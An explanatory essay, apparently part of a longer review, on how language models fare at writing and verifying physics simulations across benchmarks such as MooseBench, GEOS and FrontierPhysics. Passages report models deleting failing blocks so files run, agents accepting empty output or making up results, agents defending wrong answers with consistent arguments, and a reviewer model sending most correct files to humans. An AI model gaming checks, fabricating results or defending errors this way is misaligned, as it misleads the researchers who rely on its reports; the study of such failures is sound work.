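The perfect scores on *GPUPhysBench* may not generalise to other scientific work. Claude Opus 5, which passed everything in that benchmark, completed 30 per cent of the Terminal-Bench project's 70 tasks drawn from real scientific work, more than any other model tested. The tasks range from the life sciences to engineering, so the figure doesn't measure simulation in particular.

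Engineers rarely write a fluid simulator from scratch. They use large packages with their own file formats and conventions. Several studies have tested language models on these packages, and the scores are mostly much lower than for code written from scratch. The studies used different models, tools and documentation, and each of these differences may explain part of the gap.

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of tools most clearly, because it kept the model the same and changed the setup around it. The benchmark covers computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of moving liquids and gases. It appeared in February 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are out of date. The best model correctly answered 92 per cent of 90 multiple-choice questions on the subject. The best success rate was about 14 per cent on 24 tasks that asked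 for a Python program and supplied the equations and boundary conditions, but didn't let the model run its code. Unfamiliarity with Python can't explain the low rate, since models know the language well.

The harder part of the benchmark used OpenFOAM, a free package that typically needs six or seven input files with 300 to 600 lines in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in this part, got 4.5 per cent of 110 basic cases right when it had only the prompt. The researchers then placed it in an agent system called Foam-Agent, which could search for the files of similar simulations and review failed runs so that the model could try again. The model got 20 per cent right with the search alone, 24.5 per cent with the review alone and 33.6 per cent with both. With both, it got 25 per cent right on 16 advanced cases that no tutorial closely matched.

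However, the effect depended on how the system used the help. In a second agent system, MetaOpenFOAM, the same model got 14.5 per cent of the basic cases right with the reviewer alone and 13.6 per cent with the search added. The reviewer's feedback was also better at fixing crashes than wrong results. Adding the reviewer to Foam-Agent's search raised the share of cases that ran from 37 to 84 per cent, but raised the share that were right by only 14 percentage points.

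The test for "right" was lenient. Somasekharan and colleagues calculated

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum y_i^2}$$

where the y's are the reference values and the ŷ's those from the generated simulation, and accepted a result if this was at most 10 per cent. Because the formula squares the errors, a simulation in which every value is 30 per cent too high has an NMSE of 9 per cent and counts as accurate. The success rates for OpenFOAM would probably be lower under a stricter rule.

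Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, also found that an agent improves what its tools check. They tested ten models, most of them much newer, including ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received a standard description of a pipe network, with its pumps, valves and tanks, and had to write functions that turn any such description into a simulation. The targets were WNTR, a Python library for water networks, and Modelica, a language in which the user states equations and connections instead of a sequence of commands.

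For two of the models, the researchers also tried a coding agent that could revise its code until it ran. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of Modelica functions that ran rose from 46 per cent for the plain model to 85 per cent with the agent. When the agent had no check on whether the code ran, the share was only 26 per cent, so working in many steps was evidently not enough without the check. But the check covered only whether the code ran, and in Modelica no component of the simulated networks behaved like the reference, with or without it.

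In WNTR, the best agent got 37.5 per cent of the components right on average. A component counted as right if its average error was at most 5 per cent of the reference values' range. The results varied so much from run to run that this average is not very informative.

Stürmer and colleagues also tested how much documentation helps. Models did better with a hand-picked selection of only the necessary functions (about 6,200 words) than with the full source code of WNTR (about 85,000 words) or the manual. Giving them no documentation sometimes worked as well as giving them the manual. A person who already knows which functions matter can therefore help a model a lot by selecting them.

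The effect of a model's familiarity with a programming language is harder to isolate. The researchers conclude that familiarity matters more than a model's size, and point to Qwen3-Coder-Next, a fairly small model that did well in Python but almost completely failed in Modelica. They also asked all ten models for a complete Modelica file for one of the networks, and none produced a valid one. The models' greater familiarity with Python probably explains much of the difference. But the Modelica networks also had more complicated controls, such as the regulation of a tank's level, and their method wasn't fully specified. The descriptions said only "valve" or "pump" where the Modelica library offers several kinds of each, so the models had to guess.

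For the same reason, the study doesn't support its broader conclusion that language models can't reason about physical laws. WNTR and the Modelica library already contain the physics. The language models had to pick the right components, connect them and convert the units. Someone who knows fluid dynamics well could still fail at all of that.

A much smaller model can use an unfamiliar software package if people first give it suitable tools and a reference result to check against. *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (Bamber and Wong, 2026) used Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU. The model had to simulate a beam of electrons hitting a silicon plate two millimetres thick and record how much energy each electron left in the plate. It used TOPAS, which lets users control Geant4, a standard particle physics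 toolkit, through text files. The model could search the documentation, check its syntax, run the simulation and compare the result with the reference.

In 21 of 50 runs (42 per cent), the distribution of energies was statistically indistinguishable from the reference. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent. Few of the failures had to do with physics. In 16 runs the model used up its *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once, usually after repeatedly consulting the documentation. Four runs ended in errors that it couldn't fix, and another four finished without a comparison, mostly because the model couldn't find the reference file. Only five runs produced a complete simulation that the comparison rejected. In one rejected example, the average energy matched the reference and the spread differed by about 2 per cent.

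Of the 26 runs that reached a comparison, 81 per cent matched. But after a mismatch, the system gave the model the result of the comparison and let it try again, up to five attempts in all, an advantage it wouldn't have in real work. Bamber and Wong also developed their tools with the prompt they later used for the test, and they warn that the success rate may be lower for others. They didn't run the model without the documentation, so their study doesn't show how much the documentation helped. The documentation also had a drawback, since failed runs ended with about twice as much text in the context window as successful ones.

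None of these studies gave Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol an unfamiliar package along with its manual and a way to run it, so it is hard to say how far weaker models explain the low scores. Surface Evolver Bench, created by Yann Henon and tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI, has a suitable design for such a test. Its 16 tasks use Surface Evolver, an old program that calculates the shapes of liquid surfaces under surface tension. Agents can consult the documentation and run the simulator before they submit a file. The benchmark then runs the file and compares the liquid's volume, area and energy with a reference solution. Its main score gives partial credit, as the line counts did in 2023, so the stricter pass rate is the better guide to whether somebody could use the result.

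### A research solver in a few days

All these tasks are small next to the programs that research groups maintain for years. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes an attempt to write one of those programs with Claude Opus 4.6. Mishra-Sharma, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had the model write a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Such a program tracks light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe. Its equations all depend on one another, and a small error early in the calculation shifts everything after it.

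Cosmologists already have two trusted programs for this, CLASS and CAMB. The new one was meant to do everything CLASS does and also calculate how its results change when the inputs change, which makes it much faster to fit a model of the universe to observations. Mishra-Sharma knew the field only in outline. He agreed on a plan with Claude and had it keep a record of its progress, including failed attempts, so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. In his example of a possible entry, a solver fails because the equations are too stiff, and the agent switches to another. Claude tested its work against CLASS throughout, and Mishra-Sharma sometimes checked on its progress from his phone.

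After a few days, the program's results agreed with those of CLASS to within 1 per cent. The target had been 0.1 per cent, which is about how closely CLASS and CAMB agree. The agreement was still not good enough in some regimes, and Mishra-Sharma doesn't consider the program ready for production use. But he estimates that agents can compress months or even years of researchers' work into days. That estimate compares an unfinished program with finished ones, and the last part of such a project may well take the longest. The account is also a company's description of its own product, and Claude itself reconstructed the accuracy figures for the progress chart.

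According to the post, Claude confused coordinate conventions and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. For a while it tested the program with only one set of cosmological parameters, so it missed errors that appear only for other values. It recovered because it could keep comparing its numbers with those from CLASS and trace a disagreement back to the step where it began. Someone simulating a system for which no trusted program exists has nothing comparable to test against.

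## Code that runs but computes the wrong thing

A program with a *silent error* runs normally but produces a wrong result, with no error message to warn the user. A completed run shows only that the computer could carry out the instructions, not that the instructions were correct. The second premise of the 2023 argument requires a language model to notice silent errors.

### Two silent errors

Take a thin rod of length 1 that no heat can enter or leave. Its temperature u, on some convenient scale, starts out as (x − 0.5)² at each point x, so both ends are at 0.25 and the middle is at 0. Heat then spreads along the rod according to

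$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point changes. The right side is positive where a point is colder than the average of its neighbours, so cold points warm up and hot ones cool down. The constant D sets the speed. Since the rod keeps all its heat, its average temperature never changes, and in the end every point has that temperature:

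$$\int_0^1 (x-0.5)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

To insulate the ends, the program has to set the *slope* of the temperature to zero there, because heat flows only where the temperature differs from one point to the next. In some packages, this instruction differs by a single word from the one that fixes the *temperature* at the ends. If the program fixes the temperature at both ends at 1 instead, it runs without an error message and the rod settles at 1, twelve times too high. The solver has correctly solved a different problem, in which the ends of the rod are kept at a temperature of 1.

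Now take a weight on a frictionless spring, in units where its position x obeys x″ = −x. The further the weight is from the centre, the harder the spring pulls it back. The simple method used for the coffee, known as the *forward Euler method*, calculates the next position and velocity v from the present ones, here with a time step h of 0.1:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\,x$$

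The energy is proportional to x² + v², and without friction it should stay constant. But inserting the two formulas gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + v_{\text{new}}^2 = (1+h^2)\,(x^2+v^2)$$

so every step multiplies the energy by 1.01. One per cent sounds harmless, but 1.01 to the power of 1,000 is about 21,000. After 1,000 steps, or about 16 swings, the weight travels about 145 times as far as it did at the start. This time the equation was right and the method ruined the result. A small change would largely cure it. If the program uses the *new* velocity to calculate the new position, the energy stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value, and somebody reading the code could easily overlook which of the two velocities it uses.

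### Working back from the input file to the equations

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make mistakes like the one with the rod when using MOOSE, a free package that simulates heat, fluids, deforming solids and combinations of these. A MOOSE user lists building blocks in an input file, and each block adds one term to the equations. For the rod, one block would add the rate of change, another would add the spreading of heat, and two more would set what happens at the ends.

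Because each block has a fixed meaning, the researchers' program can look up every block in a table and list the terms, the boundary and initial conditions, the coefficients, and whether the simulation follows changes over time. This step uses no language model, so the same file always produces the same list.

Their benchmark, MooseBench, describes 220 simulations in words, and experts wrote a correct input file for each. The Intent Fidelity Score (IFS) compares the list from a model's file with the list from the experts' file:

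$$\text{IFS} = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of failed checks}}{\text{total weight of all checks}}$$

A missing rate of change has a weight of 4, a wrong main term 3, a wrong type of boundary or initial condition 2, and a wrong number 1. If we count only the rod's two terms, two ends and starting profile, the weights total 13. Mistakenly fixing the temperature at both ends gets two boundary conditions wrong, so the file would score 1 − 4/13, or about 0.69. The researchers set the threshold for a good file at 0.85.

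They then compared two ways of repairing the models' files, each with at most a couple of rounds. The language model received MOOSE's error messages in one and a list of discrepancies in the equations in the other. In both, a fixed program filled in missing technical details.

| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran, IFS at least 0.85 | Ran, IFS below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
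| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

With error messages alone, about half of the files that ran fell below the threshold, compared with about a third with feedback on the equations. Official documentation made little difference to this problem. When DeepSeek V4 Flash had the documentation as well as the error messages, 38.2 per cent of all cases still ran but scored below 0.85.

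Boundary conditions caused the most trouble. In their first attempts, the three models got at least one boundary condition wrong or left it out in 56 to 66 per cent of cases. One prompt described a surface that cools by giving off heat to the air, but the model fixed the surface at the temperature of the air, so the computed temperature near that surface was off by about 80 degrees.

Repair could also make a file worse, because the easiest way to remove an error message is often to delete whatever caused it. In a simulation of a deforming solid, one block referred to a material property that the file didn't define. The language model removed the blocks for the stresses in the solid, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In a separate test on 20 cases, the researchers told DeepSeek V4 Flash to fall back on a minimal version if the full simulation was difficult. In a problem about carbon spreading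 into hot steel, for example, the model left out the carbon. MOOSE accepted 16 files instead of 4, but the average score hardly changed.

The 40 per cent figure is approximate. "Ran" means MOOSE accepted the file in a brief test, so some simulations may have failed later. The prompt for using error messages to repair files was deliberately generic, and a more specific one might have worked better. The score can also be too strict, as when one file got 0.80 partly because the researchers' program read a coefficient as text instead of a number. It can be too lenient as well, because a missing heat source has a weight of only 0.7, less than a wrong number. With these weights, a simulation that needs one main term, two boundary conditions and one heat source would still score about 0.91 if the source were missing, although the object it describes would never heat up.

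Other errors don't affect the score at all. It doesn't cover the resolution of the grid, the size of the time steps or whether the solver reached a solution, so the spring simulation would get full marks even though its energy grew 21,000-fold. The score can also miss wrong numbers for a material. Among 766 imperfect first attempts by four models, 12.5 per cent had only wrong coefficients or material properties, and these scored 0.94 on average. In one of them, the prompt gave a thermal conductivity of 3 but the file used 0.3. The resulting pictures looked plausible, but the heat spread ten times too slowly.

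Song and colleagues also tested three smaller or cheaper models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed nearly every task when *GPUPhysBench* gave them the equations and might well make fewer of these mistakes.

### Valid files and wrong pressures

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026), a study from Stanford University, shows the same gap in work with GEOS, a free program that simulates fluids and rock deep underground. Engineers use GEOS to study carbon dioxide storage. The study's system divides the work of preparing a GEOS simulation between a language model and a set of fixed rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input files. A much smaller model, Llama-3 8B, commented on the progress but made no decisions.

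The researchers made 80 attempts, 20 with each of four versions of the system. Half the attempts simulated a plume of carbon dioxide rising through the rock, and the other half simulated two wells, one injecting carbon dioxide and the other drawing fluid out. To be accepted, a simulation had to finish, pass a set of physical checks and match the request.

| What the system used | Files in a valid format | Accepted simulations |
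|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With reference material | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also with rules that correct inconsistencies in the file | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also with rules that calculate the starting state and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The reference material (documentation, example files and instructions) eliminated format problems but did not improve acceptance. Before the last set of rules was added, all ten plume simulations started from the wrong pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well simulations had the wrong relation between the pressure in the wells and the pressure in the rock, and a check stopped the tenth before it began. Deep underground, the starting pressure depends on the weight of the water above, and therefore on the water's density. The last set of rules calculated this from GEOS's own fluid model, so the language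 model no longer had to supply the numbers.

The perfect score therefore shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do its part once fixed rules were used to handle a difficult piece of physics. It is weak evidence of how well the approach would work on new problems, because the researchers had used these two problems while developing the rules.

The researchers had also run into the deletion problem during development, when the language model rewrote a whole input file to get rid of warnings about scheduled events. The rewrite also removed the event that made GEOS run the solver, so the simulation ended without taking a time step. The finished system restricts repairs to small edits of an existing file and checks that the rest stays intact. It needed one edit to correct each of the three defects that the researchers planted. They had chosen defects that the system was designed to repair, so the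 test shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would succeed on other errors.

### Which errors each check catches

Programmers have several ways to find silent errors, but none finds all of them. The table applies six checks to the spring and to two versions of the rod. In the second version, the ends are correctly insulated, but D is ten times too small. In both versions of the rod, the mistake is in the input and the solver works correctly.

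| Check | Rod with ends held at 1 | Rod with D too small | Spring with forward Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation law | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Testing the solver on a known solution | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Finer grid or shorter steps | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Independent program | Caught | Caught | Caught if its method differs |
| Looking at the output | Easily missed | Easily missed | Caught |
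| Comparing the equations | Caught | Sometimes caught | Missed |

A conservation check tests whether a quantity that shouldn't change, such as the total heat in an insulated rod or the energy of the spring, stays constant. It misses a wrong D because the rod still loses no heat and settles at 1/12, but at the wrong speed. If D should be 1 but is set to 0.1, the ends of the rod are at about 0.157 after a tenth of a time unit instead of about 0.085.

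A simulation can also conserve mass but model a different scenario from the one requested. During the development of the GEOS system, a prompt specified injecting 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for four years, followed by six years without injection. The generated files set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms per second and didn't stop the injection after four years. The simulation still passed the conservation check because the increase in stored carbon dioxide matched the amount injected. Catching the error required comparing the file with the prompt.

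Taverniers and colleagues planted seven more errors in a valid file and switched off the checks on the input. Four of the errors kept GEOS from starting, one failed the physical checks afterwards, and two passed. One of those two gave the rock a negative density. The other made the cap rock, which is supposed to keep the carbon dioxide from rising, as permeable as the storage rock below it. The leaky cap rock made no difference to the results over the simulated period. It might have affected a simulation of storage over centuries, but somebody might already have relied on the file by then.

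Testing a solver on a problem with a known solution is stricter, as long as there is one. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) notes that exact solutions cover only a small part of the cases that a code has to handle. Programmers get around this by inventing a solution and changing the equation to fit it, a technique called the *method of manufactured solutions*. For the rod with D = 1, one can simply decide that the answer should be

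$$u = e^{-t}\cos(\pi x)$$

This has zero slope at both ends, as insulation requires, but it doesn't satisfy the original equation. It does so if an artificial source of heat adds exactly what is missing,

$$s = (\pi^2 - 1)\,e^{-t}\cos(\pi x)$$

The programmer adds this source, runs the program and compares the result with the invented answer, which doesn't have to describe anything in nature. If the program has a sign wrong somewhere, the result won't match the invented answer.

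Halving the step size should also halve the error of the forward Euler method and quarter that of a second-order method. If the error of a second-order solver only halves, the code probably contains a mistake, even if the results look good. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), on a program for simulating plasmas, calls checking how fast the error shrinks the most rigorous test of a numerical implementation. *OpenSBLI* (2016), written long before language models could produce such code, reports using the same test on a system that generates fluid solvers automatically. The errors of six methods of increasing accuracy shrank as expected, except where they reached the limits of the computer's precision.

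These tests examine the solver, though, which an expert may have tested thoroughly years ago. When a language model writes an input file for MOOSE or GEOS, the mistake is usually in the file. A model that writes its own solver, as in *GPUPhysBench*, can make mistakes in both the solver and its input.

Refining the steps is a check that also works without a known solution. If the spring simulation covers the same stretch of time with steps of 0.01, its energy grows by a factor of 2.7 instead of 21,000, and with steps of 0.001 it grows by about 10 per cent. A result that changes this much with the step size is unreliable. The rod with its ends held at 1, by contrast, settles at 1 however fine the grid, which could reassure a user.

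Refinement can also show where an error comes from. Taverniers and colleagues simulated a column of wet ground under a load, a problem with an exact solution. Doubling the number of grid cells reduced the largest error in the ground's movement only from 3.3 to 3.1 per cent. Making the time steps four times shorter then cut it to 1.1 per cent, so the time steps were the main source of the error. In another test, they made the first time step of a valid simulation a thousand times longer and switched off one of the solver's safeguards. The simulation finished and passed every physical check, yet its results differed from the original results by up to 8.6 per cent.

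A second program written by other people can catch almost any kind of mistake, unless they made the same one. Few fields have two independent programs like cosmology's CLASS and CAMB. For a published benchmark on carbon dioxide storage, Taverniers and colleagues ran an input file written by an expert and compared the results with those in an official entry. In one region, the amount of mobile carbon dioxide agreed to within about 1.6 per cent over the simulated period, but the amount dissolved in the water there after 1,000 years was more than twice as large as in the official entry. Both simulations used GEOS, so the comparison wouldn't have exposed an error in the simulator itself. Where no second program exists, a published problem with an agreed reference value is an easier substitute. *MarkovSim* (2026) tests an agent system on six such problems, and runs each three times because an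 agent may solve a problem once and fail the next time.

Finally, somebody can look at the output. A quick look would expose the error in the spring example, but it might miss the one in the rod example, since values of 1 and 1/12 both appear as flat lines on a graph. If the plotting program picks the scale, only the numbers on the axis differ.

Shende and Camburn (2026) automated the visual inspection of simulations in *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simulation, then examined eight frames of the resulting animation and sent the code back for correction if the physics looked wrong. Programs written in a single attempt, without this check, had some obvious errors, such as a checkerboard pattern in what should have been a smooth electromagnetic wave. Another program was supposed to show heat spreading over time but calculated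 only the final state. Its picture looked physically plausible, so a viewer who didn't know the request would have had no reason to suspect an error.

The visual check also made mistakes. It at first classified a slowly mixing fluid as motionless, and it marked down a correct simulation of chemical patterns because the energy wasn't constant, although such a system should lose energy. Shende and Camburn report an average accuracy of 91 per cent over seven scenarios. But the scores came from the same visual check that guided the corrections, so the figure is weak evidence that the simulations were right.

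### The model or the system around it

Language models seem to be poor at noticing silent errors on their own. Ali-Dib and Menou found that GPT-4 struggled to recognise when a simulation had settled into a steady state. *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce the results of physics papers, reports that the agents almost never trace a strange result back to its cause. In one task on electromagnetic fields, OpenAI's Codex wrote scripts that finished without an error but produced no data. The agents usually accepted such output as valid, and in the worst cases made up results.

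Asking an agent whether it is sure may not expose an error. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defend wrong results with sophisticated, consistent arguments, so further questions only produce more justification. The paper calls a simulation a "false summit" if it looks right to anyone below a certain level of knowledge, so a beginner would need the expertise that the agent was supposed to replace to catch the error.

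A separate reviewer can instead raise too many false alarms. Taverniers and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review twelve files that contradicted the request and twelve that didn't. It found all twelve contradictions, but it approved only one of the correct files and sent the other eleven to a human. At that rate, a person would still have to check nearly everything.

The system around the model, however, can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. In the GEOS study, it raised the number of accepted simulations from none to all 20. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect on 30 tasks that simulate wind around buildings. A basic agent delivered complete files and records for 28 of the tasks, but got credit for its numbers on only 6. With the same model and budget, a system that checked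 the work while it was in progress got credit on 17 and used about 13 per cent less text. Credit required raw data from which a separate program could recalculate the reported values, so some of the failures may have been due to bad record-keeping rather than bad physics.

In MooseBench, giving a small model better feedback helped about as much as replacing it with a much stronger one. With only error messages as feedback, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, produced files that ran and reached the threshold in 3.6 per cent of cases. With feedback on the equations, it succeeded in 43.6 per cent, about as many as the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 with error messages alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 60 per cent with feedback on the equations, so the choice of model still mattered.

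The system's reliability depends partly on the people who build it, and the rules for GEOS cover only the kinds of simulation that Taverniers and colleagues wrote them for. They say that new physics would need new rules and checks. Writing these is clearly worthwhile for a familiar type of problem that engineers simulate thousands of times, but for a problem that comes up once, it may take longer than setting up the simulation by hand.

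Language models could also take over more of the checking. Coding agents running on Claude and GPT models helped to write the fixed rules and checks for GEOS, under the direction and review of the lead author. If agents become good enough to write such checks without supervision, language models will have written most of the surrounding system too. Their checks would help most with slips, such as a mistyped coefficient or a deleted term, and less with misunderstandings, because an agent that misreads a problem can build the same wrong assumption into both the simulation and its checks. For example, whoever writes a check for the energy has to know that it should stay constant in some systems but not in others, such as the chemical patterns.

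## Choosing the physics when nobody specifies it

An agent that misreads a problem can write a correct solver, check it carefully and still answer the wrong question. The third premise of the 2023 argument is that language models can choose the right physics themselves. To do this, a model must decide which effects to include, at what scale, with which approximation and over what time period, and know when to stop.

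### Whether the Moon matters

In Ali-Dib and Menou's example of the satellite, whether the Moon's gravity matters depends on what the calculation is for.

The Moon pulls on the Earth almost as strongly, kilogram for kilogram, as on the satellite, so only the small difference between the two pulls changes the satellite's path around the Earth. As a fraction of the Earth's own pull on the satellite, this difference is at most about

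$$2\,\frac{m_{\text{Moon}}}{m_{\text{Earth}}}\left(\frac{r}{d}\right)^3$$

where r is the satellite's distance from the centre of the Earth, d is the Moon's distance, and the Moon has about 1/81 of the Earth's mass. For a satellite 400 kilometres up, this comes to about one part in 7 million. Someone who wants to photograph a city on the satellite's next pass can leave the Moon out, since it shifts the satellite by only some metres during a lap of 93 minutes. But they can't treat the Earth as a perfect sphere, because its bulge at the equator has an effect about 10,000 times larger.

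A television satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, has to stay above the same point on the equator for years. The Moon's effect there is only about 1/31,000 of Earth's gravity, but it builds up and tilts the orbit by roughly 0.6 degrees a year. After two years without corrections, the satellite would swing more than a degree north and south every day, and a large fixed dish could lose it. A simulation that includes the Moon for this reason should also include the Sun, whose effect is almost half as large.

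A program can treat the satellite as a single point in both calculations, but not when calculating whether its solar panels will shake. It can follow every lap in short time steps, or average over many laps and track only the orbit's slow tilt. Averaging is much faster but doesn't show where the satellite is at noon. For photographing the city, the program needs to simulate one lap. To find out when the low satellite will fall, it has to continue until the thin air drags the satellite down, and nobody knows in advance how many laps that takes.

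A wrong choice can look careful. If a program adds the Moon's pull on the low satellite but holds the Earth fixed, it overstates the Moon's effect by a factor of about 28 and still runs without an error message.

### Problems with one right answer

Whoever writes a well-posed problem has already made most of these choices and included enough information to determine a single answer. The best language models now solve most such problems, although published scores long suggested otherwise.

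In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, only 19 were the model's. In 194 cases the question or the reference solution was at fault, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution gave the same value as √6·P/18.

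The corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult expert-level exam, and from 32.3 to 87.5 per cent on CritPt, a benchmark of research-style problems. The two CritPt scores don't cover the same questions, because the physicists reviewed only 56 of the 70 and kept 54. But GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 before anyone changed their wording, so most of the difference came from how the answers were graded.

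For the third premise, the repairs to the questions are more informative than the scores. One CritPt problem was to calculate the energy of a magnetic system, but it didn't state which of two conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a physicist added the missing convention. In another benchmark, on the theory of solids and other dense matter, physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions. The repairs were fair to the models, since nobody could have known which answer the question's author wanted. But real projects also have gaps that somebody has to fill, and the corrected scores measure how well a model does after an expert has filled them.

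Some of the remaining errors were still errors of judgement. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, but in all four attempts GPT-5.6 Sol applied this rule to the points where the fragments land without checking whether its conditions held. The fragments can land at different times, so the landing points don't describe the system at any one moment.

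Models may have seen some of these questions during training. Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore, and his colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 50 small, unpublished research results, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. Their test, TheoPhysEval, appeared as a preprint on 9 October 2026 and in a revised version on 12 November, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). The physicists first scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 90 per cent. When they showed it their own solutions for comparison, it found subtle mistakes in some of them. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average computing cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

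The Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) adds that the problems tested the use of known methods, not new discoveries. Models did about as well without internet access, so they weren't simply looking up the answers. The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed, which no other model solved either, asked for the differential equation behind a given curve. Its ambiguous wording left part of the choice open, though this is only one case.

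### Research projects that leave the choices open

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research projects. The tasks cover nine fields, including astrophysics and fluid dynamics. The physicists reported that the original projects had taken them about 270 days on average. An agent receives a brief like the one a professor might give at the start of a project. It then has up to ten hours to search the literature, choose its methods, do the work and hand in numerical results and a paper.

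In one task, the agent has to find the laser setting at which a long row of strontium atoms changes from disorder to an alternating pattern. It can take measurements on a simulated apparatus, but with at most three atoms, so it needs a model that also works for longer rows. The simplest standard model isn't accurate enough at this laser strength, and the two ends of a finite row distort the result. The agent has to decide which correction to add, how many atoms to simulate and how to extrapolate from those results, because the brief includes these questions but no answers.

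The grading has two parts. First, a fixed program compares the numerical results with reference values. Then a reviewer agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, examines the paper, the code and the record of the agent's work against criteria that the task's author wrote. Some criteria are *blockers*, which an attempt must meet to pass. The others determine a quality score,

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum w_i s_i}{2\sum w_i}$$

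where s is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how well the attempt meets the criterion, and the weight w runs from 1 to 10. An attempt that fails a single numerical test or blocker gets a score of zero, however good the rest of it is.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate of the 22 models. It passed 46 of 168 attempts (three per task), or 27.4 per cent, and met all the numerical checks in 45.8 per cent. The pass rate understates how well the model can simulate, because a pass also requires a paper that the task's author would consider scientifically valid and publishable. The numerical figure isn't a pure measure of simulation either, because only 61 per cent of the tasks involve simulation.

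Five models took both this test and Raju's:

| Model | TheoPhysEval | FrontierPhysics, numerical checks | FrontierPhysics, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 7.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 42% | 7.1% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 had also passed 86 per cent of the tasks in *GPUPhysBench*, where the prompts state the method.

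Part of the gap probably comes from the length of a research project rather than from poor judgement. A project is much longer than a day's calculation, so it offers more opportunities for mistakes. An agent that solves 92 per cent of day-long problems would complete a chain of ten only 43 per cent of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 5.5's result on the numerical checks. This explanation fits GPT-6 Astra less well, because at 98 per cent per problem its success rate would fall to 39 per cent only over a chain of about 46.

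### Why GPT-6 Astra failed

The task writers read GPT-6 Astra's attempts and explained what had gone wrong, and a team of physicists checked their explanations. Of the 168 attempts in this audit, 143 had failed, often for several reasons. Weak rigour contributed to 48 per cent of the failures, poor physical judgement to 34 per cent, problems with the literature to 27 per cent, and missed or misunderstood instructions to 26 per cent. Outright physics errors were rarer, occurring in fewer than one in five failures according to the labels published for each attempt.

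Several of the failures involved the same kinds of choices as the satellite task. In a task about a twisted Slinky, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong scale. It treated the spring as a whole instead of studying the motion of the individual coils, so it couldn't explain how sideways motion turns into twisting. In one attempt at designing a trap for charged atoms, it used formulas for electrodes without gaps, although the trap had a slit. In a task on electrons in graphene, it left out how the electrons weaken an external electric field. The audit classifies this last case as a physics error and adds that an inexperienced human might have made it too. Not knowing about an effect is evidently hard to distinguish from not realising that it matters.

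A typical failure of rigour is *circular self-checking*, in which the agent's check relies on the same wrong assumption as its result. Suppose an agent leaves the Moon out of its calculation for the geostationary satellite. Using shorter time steps won't reveal the mistake, and neither will a second program that also omits the Moon. The agent can find it only by comparing the result with something from outside the calculation, such as a measured position or a published orbit. In one FrontierPhysics task, which involved finding useful designs among many candidates, GPT-6 Astra checked its results with the same model that had produced them.

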